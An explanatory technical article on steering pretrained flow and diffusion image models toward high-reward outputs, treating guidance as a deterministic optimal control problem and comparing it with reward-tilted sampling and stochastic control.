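# Reward guidance of pretrained flow and diffusion models as deterministic optimal control

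## What is reward guidance of a pretrained flow model?

Reward guidance is a family of methods for steering a generative model toward outputs that score well on a chosen measure, called a reward. The reward might measure how well an image fits its caption, or how closely a restored photograph agrees with the blurry original. The steering happens during generation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Flow and diffusion models turn random noise into an image, a video or a molecule through a sequence of small changes. At some or all of these changes, a guidance method adds a push in the direction that should raise the reward of the finished sample. Choosing when, how hard and in which direction to push is a problem in optimal control theory, the mathematics of finding the best way to steer a system over time.

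### From noise to data

At the core of a flow model is a neural network that represents a velocity field, $b(x,t)$. Here $x$ is the current state, a long list of numbers that encodes an image, and $t$ is time, which runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (data). To make a sample, the sampling program draws a starting state from a Gaussian distribution and solves the differential equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = b(x,t)$$

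up to $t=1$. In practice it works in steps: evaluate the network at the current state, move a short distance along the result, repeat. The simplest such scheme, the Euler method, sets $x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Delta t\, b(x_t,t)$. It costs one network call per step, which is also how *StocBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of random dynamics, accounts for it. The usual unit of cost is therefore the number of function evaluations, or NFE, the count of calls to the generative network per sample.

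The velocity field is learned by regression. Each training step takes a noise vector $x_0$ and a data point $x_1$, picks a point on the straight line between them, $I_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and fits the network to the line's direction, $x_1 - x_0$. Many such lines cross at any given point, so the best least-squares fit is the average of their directions, $b(x,t) = \mathbb{E}[x_1 - x_0 \mid I_t = x]$ (Boffi, Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden, 2025, *How to build a consistency model*).

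This averaging is why sampling takes many steps. At $t=0$ the state carries no information about which data point it will become, so the velocity points at the mean of all the training images (or of all those that fit the prompt), and one long step in that direction would produce a blurry image. As $t$ grows, fewer data points remain compatible with the state, and the average sharpens. *How to Guide Your Flow* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical requirement at 50 to 100 network calls. Sampling time is nearly proportional to the number of steps. The base version of Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), an open-weights image model, takes 50 steps and 1.7 seconds to generate a one-megapixel image on a GB300 data-center processor, while a version trained to finish in 16 steps takes 0.55 seconds.

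### The deterministic side of diffusion

Diffusion models, in their original form, sample with fresh randomness at every step. Their equation has a drift $f$ and a noise term of size $g$: $dx = f\,dt + g\,dw$, where $dw$ stands for a small random kick. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, derived a deterministic equation that does the same job. They looked at the density $\rho_t$ of a whole population of samples. Random kicks spread that density out, and a steady drift from crowded regions toward sparse ones spreads it in exactly the same way, so the drift can replace the kicks:

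$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x,t) - \tfrac{1}{2} g(t)^2\, \nabla \log \rho_t(x).$$

This is the probability flow. The gradient on the right, called the score, is the quantity a diffusion network already estimates, so any trained diffusion model is also a flow model with its own velocity field. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) stresses that the stochastic sampler and the probability flow produce the same distribution at each moment but follow different paths. An intermediate state has many possible endings under the stochastic sampler but only one under the probability flow.

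Image generation has been moving toward deterministic samplers, in which all the randomness comes from the starting noise. Recent text-to-image models increasingly use flow matching, the training method described above, according to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a paper on the safety of few-step image models. Black Forest Labs (2025) built FLUX.2 on flow matching, and Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* pairs that model with an Euler scheduler, the stepping method described earlier. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) extends the approach to video and audio.

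The established theory of guidance was developed for stochastic samplers. Its goal is a reweighted distribution of outputs, and its corrections average over all the random continuations from the current state. A deterministic sampler has no random continuations, so some researchers add randomness back to make the older theory apply. Huang and colleagues instead keep the sampler deterministic and ask how best to steer the single trajectory that starts from a given noise vector. They argue that this approach suits deterministic samplers better and takes less computation. Their argument does not show that the stochastic treatment is wrong, and the two approaches have different targets.

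### The flow map

Since each state has exactly one future under the probability flow, there is a function that carries a state at time $s$ directly to its state at time $t$. This is the flow map, $X_{s,t}$. It satisfies $X_{s,t}(x_s) = x_t$ along every trajectory, and jumps compose:

$$X_{u,t}\big(X_{s,u}(x)\big) = X_{s,t}(x).$$

Going from $s$ to $u$ and then from $u$ to $t$ ends in the same place as going directly from $s$ to $t$. The exact map could produce a sample with one evaluation, $X_{0,1}(x_0)$.

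The exact flow map for an image model is unknown, but a network can learn an approximation. The usual form is $X_{s,t}(x) = x + (t-s)\,v_{s,t}(x)$, where the network outputs $v_{s,t}$, the average velocity between times $s$ and $t$. As $s$ approaches $t$, the average velocity becomes the instantaneous velocity, $v_{t,t} = b$, so a flow map network contains an ordinary flow model as a special case.

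Distillation means training such a network, the student, to reproduce the behavior of an existing model, the teacher. Boffi, Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden (2024), in *Flow map matching with stochastic interpolants*, proposed a method that they call Lagrangian distillation. Fix the starting state and let the arrival time grow slightly. The arrival point should then move at the velocity that the teacher assigns to it:

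$$\partial_t X_{s,t}(x) = b\big(X_{s,t}(x),\,t\big).$$

The training loss is the squared violation of this equation, averaged over random pairs of times. The starting states come from the same noise-to-data lines as in ordinary training, so there is no need to run the teacher to generate trajectories. A second method moves the starting point along its trajectory and penalizes any change in the endpoint. *Align Your Flow* (Sabour, Fidler and Kreis, 2025) developed versions of both. The 2025 paper by Boffi and his coauthors showed how to learn the velocity and the map together without a teacher. One reason for doing so is that the teacher's quality otherwise limits the student's.

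Boffi and colleagues reached sample quality comparable to flow matching in a tenth to a twentieth of the time on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-32. At larger scale, Huang and colleagues used a map distilled from FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter image model, and stored as a small set of add-on weights. They tested it on GenEval, a benchmark of 553 prompts in which an object detector checks whether the requested objects, counts, colors and positions appear. The original model scored 0.662 with 50 network calls, and the map scored 0.668 with eight. The map is a good substitute for the original overall on this test, but it was less accurate at counting (0.637 versus 0.697) and more accurate at assigning colors to the right objects (0.560 versus 0.475).

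A reward applies to finished samples, but a state halfway through generation is still largely noise. Besides being fast, the flow map is useful for guidance because it predicts the finished sample from any intermediate state in one call.

### What a reward is

A reward is a function $r$ that takes a finished sample and returns a number. The methods discussed here also need its gradient, the direction of change in the sample that raises the number fastest. Three rewards from the experiments of Huang and colleagues show the range.

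The simplest measures agreement with a measurement. Suppose $y$ is a photograph spoiled by motion blur and $A$ is the blurring operation. Then

$$r(x) = -\lVert Ax - y \rVert^2$$

is highest when the generated image, once blurred in the same way, matches the photograph. The same formula covers enlarging a small image ($A$ shrinks) and filling in a missing patch ($A$ masks). Current image models usually generate a compressed code that a decoder expands into pixels, so in practice the program decodes the sample before applying $A$, and the gradient passes back through the decoder.

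A human-preference score comes from networks that predict which images people will like. Here it was a weighted sum of scores from four models: HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore, which learned from human judgments of generated images, and CLIP, which measures how well an image and a text match. Together they have about 3.4 billion parameters, so this reward is a large and imperfectly understood function.

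For prompts with detailed requirements, such as two candles with only the left one lit, the team used a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text as input. The program gives the model the image and asks whether the prompt is a correct caption. The reward is $\sigma(\ell_{\text{Yes}} - \ell_{\text{No}})$, where $\ell$ is the model's raw score for each word and $\sigma$ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1. This equals the probability of "Yes" if "Yes" and "No" were the only possible answers. It varies smoothly with the image, so it provides a useful gradient, which the words themselves would not.

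### Guidance, fine-tuning and best-of-N

Guidance is one of several ways to use a reward. Another is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights so that it produces high-reward samples without further help. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning an image model by reinforcement learning, with separate reward models for aesthetics, text-image alignment, portrait quality and other goals. The extra computation happens during training, and sampling takes no more computation than before, which suits a company that serves one set of preferences to millions of users. Fine-tuning is poorly suited to restoring a single blurred photograph, because every new reward requires a new round of training.

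Best-of-N selection draws N samples, scores them and keeps the best, without changing the weights or the sampling process. It needs no gradient, but because it can only choose among samples the model would have produced anyway, returns diminish quickly as N grows. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 32 samples sits about two standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 only a little above three. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, choosing the best of 32 flow-map images by the preference reward raised the GenEval score to 0.758 and required 128 network calls per chosen image.

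Guidance uses computation to improve a sample while it forms. The reward can be changed at any time, and the original model stays intact, but each sample takes more computation than an unguided one, and the reward must usually be differentiable. Classifier-free guidance, a standard feature of image generators, is a different technique despite its name. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, for example, runs its network with and without the text prompt and combines the two velocities to strengthen the prompt's influence. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Training Free Guided Flow Matching with Optimal Control*, group classifier-free guidance with the methods that require special training, because the model must learn to take the condition as an input.

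### A state, a push and a cost

Control theory describes a system by its state, which changes over time under its own dynamics and a push that someone chooses. For a boat on a river, the state is the boat's position, the current is the dynamics, the motor supplies the push, and fuel is the cost. The pilot wants to land at a good spot without burning more fuel than the spot is worth.

In a guided flow model, the state is the partly formed sample $x$. A control $u$ is added to the pretrained velocity $b$ at each moment, so the sample follows $dx/dt = b(x,t) + u$. The reward of the finished sample is weighed against the control energy, which is the squared size of $u$ added up over the trajectory. The inverse temperature $\lambda$ sets how much control energy a gain in reward justifies. Control energy is penalized because the pretrained velocity embodies what the model knows about natural images,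 and a sample that departs far from it may no longer look like a natural image. Wang and colleagues call the balance between optimizing the reward and staying faithful to the pretrained model the key challenge of guided generation.

Without guidance, the sample is as good as the model can make it, but the reward has no effect on it. Stronger guidance raises the measured reward, but past some point the sample gets worse. In this failure, called reward hacking, the measured reward rises while the quality or content it was meant to track declines. For example, a preference network is trained on ordinary pictures, so its scores mean little for images unlike them, and following its gradient far enough tends to produce such images. When Huang and colleagues guided with the preference reward all the way to the end of generation, the pictures developed visible artifacts. A related failure is mode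 collapse, in which different starting noises all lead to nearly the same high-scoring output.

Measurement rewards fail in this way less easily than preference scores, because a measurement ties the sample to one particular scene. Huang and colleagues consider the measurement reward fairly safe on the ground that its only optimum is the true image. That claim is too strong for shrunken or masked photographs, since many images match such a measurement perfectly and most of them show nothing recognizable. The reward keeps rising even when the guidance fails, so Huang and colleagues also scored their preference-guided images on GenEval, whose object detectors were not used in the guidance.

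## How is guidance written as a control problem?

Huang and colleagues fix a noise vector $x_0$ and look for the control $u$ that solves

$$\min_u \int_0^1 \frac{\lVert u_t\rVert^2}{2\lambda}\,dt \;-\; r(x_1) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \frac{dx_t}{dt} = b(x_t,t) + u_t .$$

The unknown $u$ is a schedule of control vectors, one for each time between $t=0$ and $t=1$. Setting $u=0$ gives the unguided sample. The reward has a minus sign because the problem is a minimization. The integral of $\lVert u_t\rVert^2$ is the control energy, and the 2 in the denominator simplifies the derivatives.

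Because the push is squared, its energy depends on how it is spread over time. A steady push of size 1 over the whole interval has an energy of 1. The same total push squeezed into a tenth of the interval has size 10 and an energy of $10^2 \times 0.1 = 10$. Other things being equal, the objective therefore favors gentle, sustained steering. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) extends the theory to other penalties on the size of the push, as long as they are smooth, increasing and strictly convex. For a given sensitivity of the final reward, the optimal push is proportional to $\lambda$ with the squared penalty, but would grow only as the square root of $\lambda$ with a cubic one.

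A real sampler takes $N$ steps of length $\Delta t$. Khalafi, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *ConicFlow*, eliminate the control from the discrete problem and write the cost in terms of the path alone:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \frac{\lVert x_{k+1} - x_k - \Delta t\, b(x_k,t_k)\rVert^2}{2\lambda\,\Delta t} \;-\; r(x_N).$$

Each term measures the difference between the step taken and the step the model's velocity would give from the same state. The original unguided trajectory does not appear in these terms, so once a push has moved the sample onto a different trajectory of the model, following that trajectory adds no cost. Khalafi and colleagues also prove, under smoothness and feasibility assumptions, that the lowest cost in the $N$-step problem differs from the lowest cost in the continuous problem by at most a constant times $1/N$.

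### The same problem in other notation

OC-Flow, the method of Wang and colleagues, maximizes $\alpha\, r(x_1) - \tfrac12\int \lVert u_t\rVert^2 dt$. Dividing by $\alpha$ and changing the sign gives the problem above with $\lambda = \alpha$, so the two have the same optimal controls. *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), which uses OC-Flow as a baseline, writes its cost directly with the factor $1/(2\lambda)$. Wang and colleagues also allow a penalty on the distance between the guided and unguided final samples, which Huang and colleagues do not use.

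Two other papers multiply the energy by $\lambda/2$, so a larger $\lambda$ means weaker steering, and their $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/\lambda$ here. *Terminally constrained flow-based generative models from an optimal control perspective* (Gao, Li and Li, 2026) steers models of physical systems toward outputs that satisfy given equations. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the control problem to fine-tune an image model. It also averages the cost over many starting noises, because it trains one network to supply the push for all of them.

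*Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) applies the same problem beyond images, to robot policies in which a flow model generates the robot's next action. The reward is a learned estimate of that action's long-run value, and a weight $\beta$ replaces $\lambda$. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the robot returns to its pretrained behavior.

### What λ does

Applying no control costs no energy and earns the reward of the unguided sample, $\bar x_1$. The optimal control $u^*$, with endpoint $x_1^*$, must do at least as well. Rearranging that comparison gives

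$$\int_0^1 \lVert u_t^*\rVert^2 dt \;\le\; 2\lambda\,\big[r(x_1^*) - r(\bar x_1)\big].$$

So the optimal control uses at most $2\lambda$ units of energy for each unit of reward gained. For the vision-language reward described earlier, which lies between 0 and 1, it uses at most $2\lambda$ units in total. The inequality also shows that optimal guidance never gives a sample a lower reward than it would have had without guidance.

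An exchange rate depends on the units. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant $c$ has the same effect on the optimal control as multiplying $\lambda$ by $c$, because

$$\int \frac{\lVert u_t\rVert^2}{2\lambda}dt - c\,r(x_1) \;=\; c\left[\int \frac{\lVert u_t\rVert^2}{2c\lambda}dt - r(x_1)\right],$$

and the factor outside the brackets does not affect which control is best. A value such as $\lambda = 1$ therefore means nothing until the reward's scale is known. Preference scores differ widely in scale. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, the average HPSv2 score rose from 0.28 to 0.39 in one run, and the average PickScore rose from 21.8 to 23.2 in another. The PickScore gain is 13 times as large in raw units, which says nothing about which pictures improved more.

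Huang and colleagues deal with this in one version of their sampler by rescaling every push to the length of the model's own velocity and multiplying it by a tuned constant $\eta$. The same $\eta$ then works for rewards with very different gradients. But $\eta$ is no longer the $\lambda$ of the control problem, because rescaling amounts to using a different $\lambda$ at every step, larger where the reward gradient is weak.

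For a fixed reward, raising $\lambda$ never lowers either the final reward or the energy of the optimal control. Take two values $\lambda_1 < \lambda_2$. Let $E_1$ and $R_1$ be the energy and reward of an optimal control for $\lambda_1$, and $E_2$ and $R_2$ those for $\lambda_2$. Neither control can improve on the other at the value for which the other is optimal, so

$$\frac{E_1}{2\lambda_1} - R_1 \le \frac{E_2}{2\lambda_1} - R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{E_2}{2\lambda_2} - R_2 \le \frac{E_1}{2\lambda_2} - R_1 .$$

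Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards and leaves $(E_1 - E_2)(1/\lambda_1 - 1/\lambda_2) \le 0$. The second factor is positive, so $E_1 \le E_2$. The right-hand inequality then gives $R_1 \le R_2$. The argument needs no assumption about the model or the reward, but it needs global optima. An algorithm that finds only an approximate or local solution can obtain less reward at a higher $\lambda$. The result also does not rule out reward hacking, because $R$ is the measured reward.

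How far can guidance move the finished sample? Suppose that the gradient of the reward never exceeds $G$ in size and the gradient of the velocity never exceeds $M$, at least in the region the trajectories pass through. Huang and colleagues show that a small change of state at time $t$ can then grow by a factor of at most $e^{M(1-t)}$ by the end. This factor enters twice. The optimal push is $\lambda$ times the gradient of the final reward with respect to the current state (a later section derives this), so its size is at most $\lambda G e^{M(1-t)}$. The effect of that push on the endpoint can grow by the same factor again. Adding up over time gives

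$$\lVert x_1^* - \bar x_1\rVert \;\le\; \lambda G \int_0^1 e^{2M(1-t)}dt \;=\; \lambda G\,\frac{e^{2M}-1}{2M}.$$

The displacement is at most proportional to $\lambda$, so weak guidance changes the sample only a little. However, the bound is a poor numerical estimate, since its last factor grows from about 3 at $M=1$ to about 2,200 at $M=5$. The bound is also pessimistic, because $M$ measures how fast the velocity varies but not whether neighboring trajectories are moving apart or together.

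### An example with no drift

In a one-dimensional example, the model's velocity is zero, so without guidance the sample stays at its starting point $x_0 = 0$. The reward is $r(x) = -(x-1)^2$, which peaks at 1.

The final position is the total push, $x_1 = \int u_t\,dt$. Of all the schedules that end at a given point $y$, the constant push $u_t = y$ has the least energy, $y^2$, since the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. The search over schedules thus becomes a search over a single number:

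$$\min_y \; \frac{y^2}{2\lambda} + (y-1)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative $y/\lambda + 2(y-1)$ to zero gives $x_1 = 2\lambda/(1+2\lambda)$. The total cost comes to $1/(1+2\lambda)$.

| λ | Push and endpoint $x_1$ | Control energy | Reward | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no guidance) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.028 | −0.694 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.444 | −0.111 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.952 | 0.907 | −0.002 | 0.048 |

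Most of the gain in reward comes at small $\lambda$. Going from $\lambda=1$ to $\lambda=10$ doubles the energy and adds only about a tenth of a unit of reward. The sample never reaches the peak, because the reward is nearly flat there and the last bit of movement would add too little reward to justify its energy. The displacement bound is $2\lambda$ here, since $M=0$ and the reward's slope is at most 2 between 0 and 1. The bound is close at $\lambda=0.1$ (0.2 against a true displacement of 0.167) but too loose to be useful at $\lambda=10$ (20 against 0.952).

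The same reduction works in any number of dimensions and for any reward, as long as the velocity is zero. The best control is a constant push toward the endpoint $y$ that minimizes

$$\frac{\lVert y - x_0\rVert^2}{2\lambda} - r(y).$$

With a less regular reward, the solution can jump as $\lambda$ increases. Suppose the reward has a narrow peak of height 1 at distance 1 from the start and another of height 2 at distance 3, and is zero elsewhere. The energy penalty is $1/(2\lambda)$ for reaching the near peak and $9/(2\lambda)$ for reaching the far one. The best endpoint is the starting point itself for $\lambda$ below ½, the near peak between ½ and 4, and the far peak above 4. Reward and energy rise with $\lambda$, as they must, but in two sudden steps. Similarly, a user who tunes $\lambda$ on an image model may see the picture barely change at first and then change completely.

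Real models have a velocity, but a change of variable brings the problem closer to the example. Instead of the current state, follow the predicted endpoint $X_{t,1}(x_t)$, the finished sample that the model would produce if guidance stopped now. Without control this point stands still. A push $u_t$ moves it at the rate $\nabla X_{t,1}(x_t)\,u_t$, where $\nabla X_{t,1}$ is the endpoint Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final sample with respect to the current state. The velocity has dropped out, and the effect of a push now depends on its direction and timing. Gao and colleagues use this view to build an algorithm. They treat the Jacobian $J$ as constant over one step and choose the new predicted endpoint $z$ to minimize

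$$\frac{1}{2s}(z-y)^\top G^{-1}(z-y) - r(z), \qquad G = JJ^\top,$$

where $y$ is the current predicted endpoint and $s$ sets the strength of steering over the step. (This $G$ is a matrix, unrelated to the gradient bound above.) Moving the endpoint is cheap in directions where it responds strongly to a push and expensive where it responds weakly. With zero velocity $J$ is the identity, and the formula reduces to the one in the example.

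The energy term still matters when $\lambda$ is very large. Many images can match a masked photograph, and as $\lambda$ grows, the solution approaches the one that takes the least energy to reach. Gao and colleagues prove a version of this for whole distributions: as the penalty vanishes, the outputs converge to a projection of the model's distribution onto the set that satisfies the constraints. Imposing such constraints exactly at a finite $\lambda$ requires an addition to the problem, which a later section covers.

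### What the penalty does not measure

The energy term measures departure from the velocity field, not how probable the finished sample is under the model. In the example without drift, the penalty is the squared distance from the starting point, which does not involve the sample's probability.

The difference remains when the model has a real velocity. For a model of a single number whose data follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the flow map that Huang and colleagues derive implies that the least energy needed to move the finished sample by a distance $d$ is $2d^2/\pi$, wherever the sample would otherwise have ended. Any move of two standard deviations therefore takes the same energy, about 2.5, but the effect on the sample's probability varies. Moving it from the mean to two standard deviations out makes it about 7 times less probable, moving it from two to four makes it about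 400 times less probable, and moving it from two back to the mean makes it about 7 times more probable. Gao and colleagues bound the control energy above and below by multiples of a squared Wasserstein distance, which also measures how far samples travel, in this case to turn one distribution into another.

Wang and colleagues link control energy to probability by proving that the average energy limits the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between guided and unguided samples paired with data points. The proof compares two Gaussians of equal width $\sigma$ whose centers the control has moved apart. Their divergence is the squared distance between the centers divided by $2\sigma^2$, so the guarantee weakens as $\sigma$ shrinks. On the straight training lines described earlier, the width at the data end is zero, so the result gives no guarantee. A second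 result covers the distributions of finished samples directly, but it needs further smoothness assumptions, and its bound includes the distance between the guided and unguided samples as well as the energy. That result led Wang and colleagues to include such a distance penalty when they edited photographs of faces.

Liu and colleagues call the energy penalty a "relaxed objective", and their fine-tuning experiments suggest that it often works as a substitute. They compared their control-based method with ReFL, which maximizes the reward directly without an energy penalty. With a reward for aesthetic quality, ReFL raised the average score from 6.0 to 10.0, but a measure of variety among its images fell from 23.1 to 5.6. The control-based method reached a score of 8.2 and kept variety at 22.1, and its images stayed much closer to the original model's by a standard distance between sets of images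 (375 against 1,338). With PickScore as the reward, it again kept more variety than ReFL, but its images ended slightly farther from the original model's (1,058 against 997).

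## How does this differ from sampling a reward-tilted distribution?

Most of the literature on guidance starts from the whole distribution of outputs instead of a single trajectory. If $\rho_1$ is the distribution of the model's unguided samples, the usual target is the reward tilt,

$$\tilde\rho_1(x) = \frac{\rho_1(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_1}\big[e^{\lambda r(x)}\big],$$

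where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that 10% of a model's images show the requested object and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. At $\lambda = 2$ the images with the object become $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely relative to the others, and their share rises to 45%. At $\lambda = 5$ it rises to 94%. Within each group the images keep their relative frequencies, and an image that the model would never produce still has probability zero.

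The tilt solves an optimization problem of its own. Among all distributions $\rho$, it maximizes the expected reward minus a KL penalty, $\mathbb{E}_\rho[r] - \tfrac1\lambda \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_1)$, where $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_1)$ is the average of $\log(\rho/\rho_1)$ over samples from $\rho$. Substituting the definition of the tilt gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[r] - \tfrac1\lambda \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_1) \;=\; \tfrac1\lambda \log Z - \tfrac1\lambda \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\tilde\rho_1).$$

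The term with $Z$ does not depend on $\rho$, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the only maximum is at $\rho = \tilde\rho_1$.

For measurement rewards, the tilt is Bayes' rule. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) uses this connection to motivate its analysis. If a photograph $y$ equals $Ax$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$, then tilting by $r(x) = -\lVert Ax-y\rVert^2$ with $\lambda = 1/(2s^2)$ gives the distribution of possible originals given the photograph. The camera's noise level fixes $\lambda$ here, whereas $\lambda$ is a free choice in the deterministic control problem.

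### How a noisy sampler reaches the tilt

The standard route to the tilt is a control problem for a sampler with randomness. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, set it out for the process

$$dX_t = \mu_t(X_t)\,dt + \sigma_t\,dB_t, \qquad \mu_t = b_t + \tfrac12\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\log\rho_t,$$

where $dB_t$ is a small random kick and $\sigma_t$ sets its size. For any choice of $\sigma_t$, this process has the same distribution at each time as the deterministic flow. Guidance adds $\sigma_t u_t$ to the drift, and the aim is to maximize

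$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(X_1) - \int_0^1 \frac{\lVert u_t\rVert^2}{2\lambda}\,dt\right].$$

This looks like the deterministic problem with an average in front, but the noise makes it possible to write down the solution. Let $W_t(x)$ be the highest expected reward, net of the remaining control cost, that is still achievable from state $x$ at time $t$. The optimal control is $u_t = \lambda\sigma_t\nabla W_t$, and $W$ satisfies

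$$\partial_t W + \mu\cdot\nabla W + \tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta W + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sigma^2\lVert\nabla W\rVert^2 = 0 .$$

The squared gradient makes this equation hard to solve. The substitution $h = e^{\lambda W}$ removes it, because $\Delta h = h\,(\lambda\Delta W + \lambda^2\lVert\nabla W\rVert^2)$, so the second-derivative term, which comes from the noise, absorbs the squared gradient exactly. What remains is the linear equation that any average over future outcomes obeys, and its solution is

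$$h_t(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(X_1)} \mid X_t = x\big].$$

The optimal guidance adds $\sigma_t^2\nabla\log h_t$ to the drift, a change known as the Doob h-transform. Dandapanthula and Boffi also give an equivalent differential equation without noise, $dx/dt = b + \tfrac12\sigma_t^2\nabla\log h_t$. In this equation, $h_t$ is still an average over all the random continuations that the noisy, unguided process could take from the current state.

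That average is hard to estimate because rare continuations can dominate it. Suppose one continuation in a thousand has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0. At $\lambda = 10$, the rare one contributes $e^{10}/1000 \approx 22$ to the average, and the others together contribute about 1. A sample of a hundred continuations will miss the rare one about nine times out of ten.

The h-transform produces the reward-tilted distribution only if the starting noise $X_0$ is also independent of the finished sample $X_1$. Guidance cannot change the starting noise, so the optimally controlled process reweights each path by $e^{\lambda r(X_1)}/h_0(X_0)$. The denominator is constant when $X_0$ and $X_1$ are independent. Otherwise, it varies from path to path and distorts the final distribution. The memoryless schedule, $\sigma_t = \sqrt{2(1-t)/t}$, makes them independent by adding enough noise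 early on to erase the starting point. Dandapanthula and Boffi credit this result to Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, whose Adjoint Matching method fine-tunes a model by solving the stochastic control problem.

The memoryless schedule is infinite at $t=0$, so practical samplers use less noise there and miss the tilt. Dandapanthula and Boffi calculated the error for bell-curve data with a quadratic reward. Let $v$ be the variance of the data and $\psi$ the squared correlation between the starting noise and the finished sample. Guidance then moves the average sample a fraction

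$$\frac{2\lambda v(1-\psi)}{1+2\lambda v(1-\psi)}$$

of the way to the reward's peak. With $\lambda = v = 1$, the fraction is 0.67 for the memoryless schedule ($\psi=0$) and 0.60 when the correlation is one half. When there is no noise at all, $\psi = 1$ and the fraction is zero. Taking the noise out of the h-transform therefore does not lead to the deterministic control problem of the previous section. It leads to no guidance at all.

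### What the control energy measures

The explanation lies in what the energy term means when there is noise. Over a short step $\Delta t$, the unguided process lands in a bell curve of variance $\sigma^2\Delta t$, and a push $g$ shifts the center of that curve by $g\,\Delta t$. By the formula for bell curves of equal width given earlier, the KL divergence between the guided and unguided steps is $\lVert g\rVert^2\Delta t/(2\sigma^2)$. Adding up the steps gives the identity that Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Steepest Guidance*, take as their starting point:

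$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{guided paths}\,\|\,\text{unguided paths}) = \int \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert g_t\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right]dt .$$

Since $g = \sigma u$, the energy penalty in the stochastic problem equals this divergence divided by $\lambda$. Under the memoryless schedule, the optimal process reweights paths only by their endpoints, so the divergence between paths equals the divergence between finished samples. The stochastic control problem and the tilt therefore have the same solution.

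As $\sigma$ shrinks, the same control $u$ produces a larger divergence. At $\sigma = 0$, any nonzero control makes the divergence infinite, because the trajectory leaves the model's only possible path. The deterministic problem drops the factor $1/\sigma^2$ and penalizes $\lVert u\rVert^2$ directly. This penalty is finite for each trajectory, but it is no longer a divergence between distributions.

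The deterministic problem can also be stated in terms of distributions, with a transport cost in place of the KL penalty. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) studies the case where a Wasserstein distance keeps the guided distribution close to the original. The solution is to draw a sample $x$ from the model and move it to the point $y$ that maximizes $r(y)$ minus a multiple of $\lVert y-x\rVert^2$. This is the deterministic control problem when the pretrained velocity is zero. For a real model, one can replace the squared distance with the least control energy that moves the finished sample from $x$ to $y$. The argument still holds because the control is optimized separately for each starting noise.

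The paper's one-dimensional example shows how different the results of tilting the distribution and moving its samples can be. Half of the model's samples lie around −2 and half around 2, each group with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the reward $-0.15(x-2)^2$ favors the right-hand group. The tilt with $\lambda=1$ raises the right-hand group's share from 50% to about 89%. Moving each sample with a penalty of 0.15 times the squared distance moved sends $x$ to $1 + x/2$. This keeps the right-hand group centered at 2 but shifts the center of the left-hand group to 0, where the model's density is only about 3% of its peak.

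A flow model's control energy is less prone to this failure than squared distance. In one dimension, conservation of probability makes the endpoint Jacobian equal to $\rho_t(x_t)/\rho_1(X_{t,1}(x_t))$, so a given push moves the predicted endpoint farthest where the model produces few samples. Crossing the gap between the groups therefore takes little energy, and a sample that has reached the gap usually does better by continuing to the other side.

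### Does control energy bound a KL divergence?

Wang and colleagues claim that it does, even for their noise-free sampler, OC-Flow. Neither of their two bounds, described earlier, proves this for the sampler as they use it.

The bound for samples paired with data points assumes that, given the data point, the state follows a bell curve of known width, and that the control depends on the data point and the time but not on the current state. The steps of the proof give

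$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\int_0^1\lVert u_t\rVert^2dt\right] \;\ge\; \sigma_1^2\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the width at the end. The appendix prints the constant as $1/(4\sigma_1^2)$, which would make the guarantee stronger as the width shrinks, but this does not follow from the preceding lines. The assumed control also differs from the one in use, since OC-Flow computes a control for each starting noise and does not know which data point it is heading for.

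The bound for finished samples has the form

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{unguided}\,\|\,\text{guided}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[A\,\lVert \bar x_1 - x_1\rVert + B\int_0^1\lVert u_t\rVert^2dt\right],$$

where $\bar x_1$ and $x_1$ are the unguided and guided endpoints of the same starting noise. It assumes Gaussian starting noise, a density that is nowhere zero, a velocity that changes at a bounded rate, and bounds on the derivatives of the inverse flow map. The proof has a gap. A change of density depends on how the displacement varies from one sample to the next, and the calculation leaves out that derivative.

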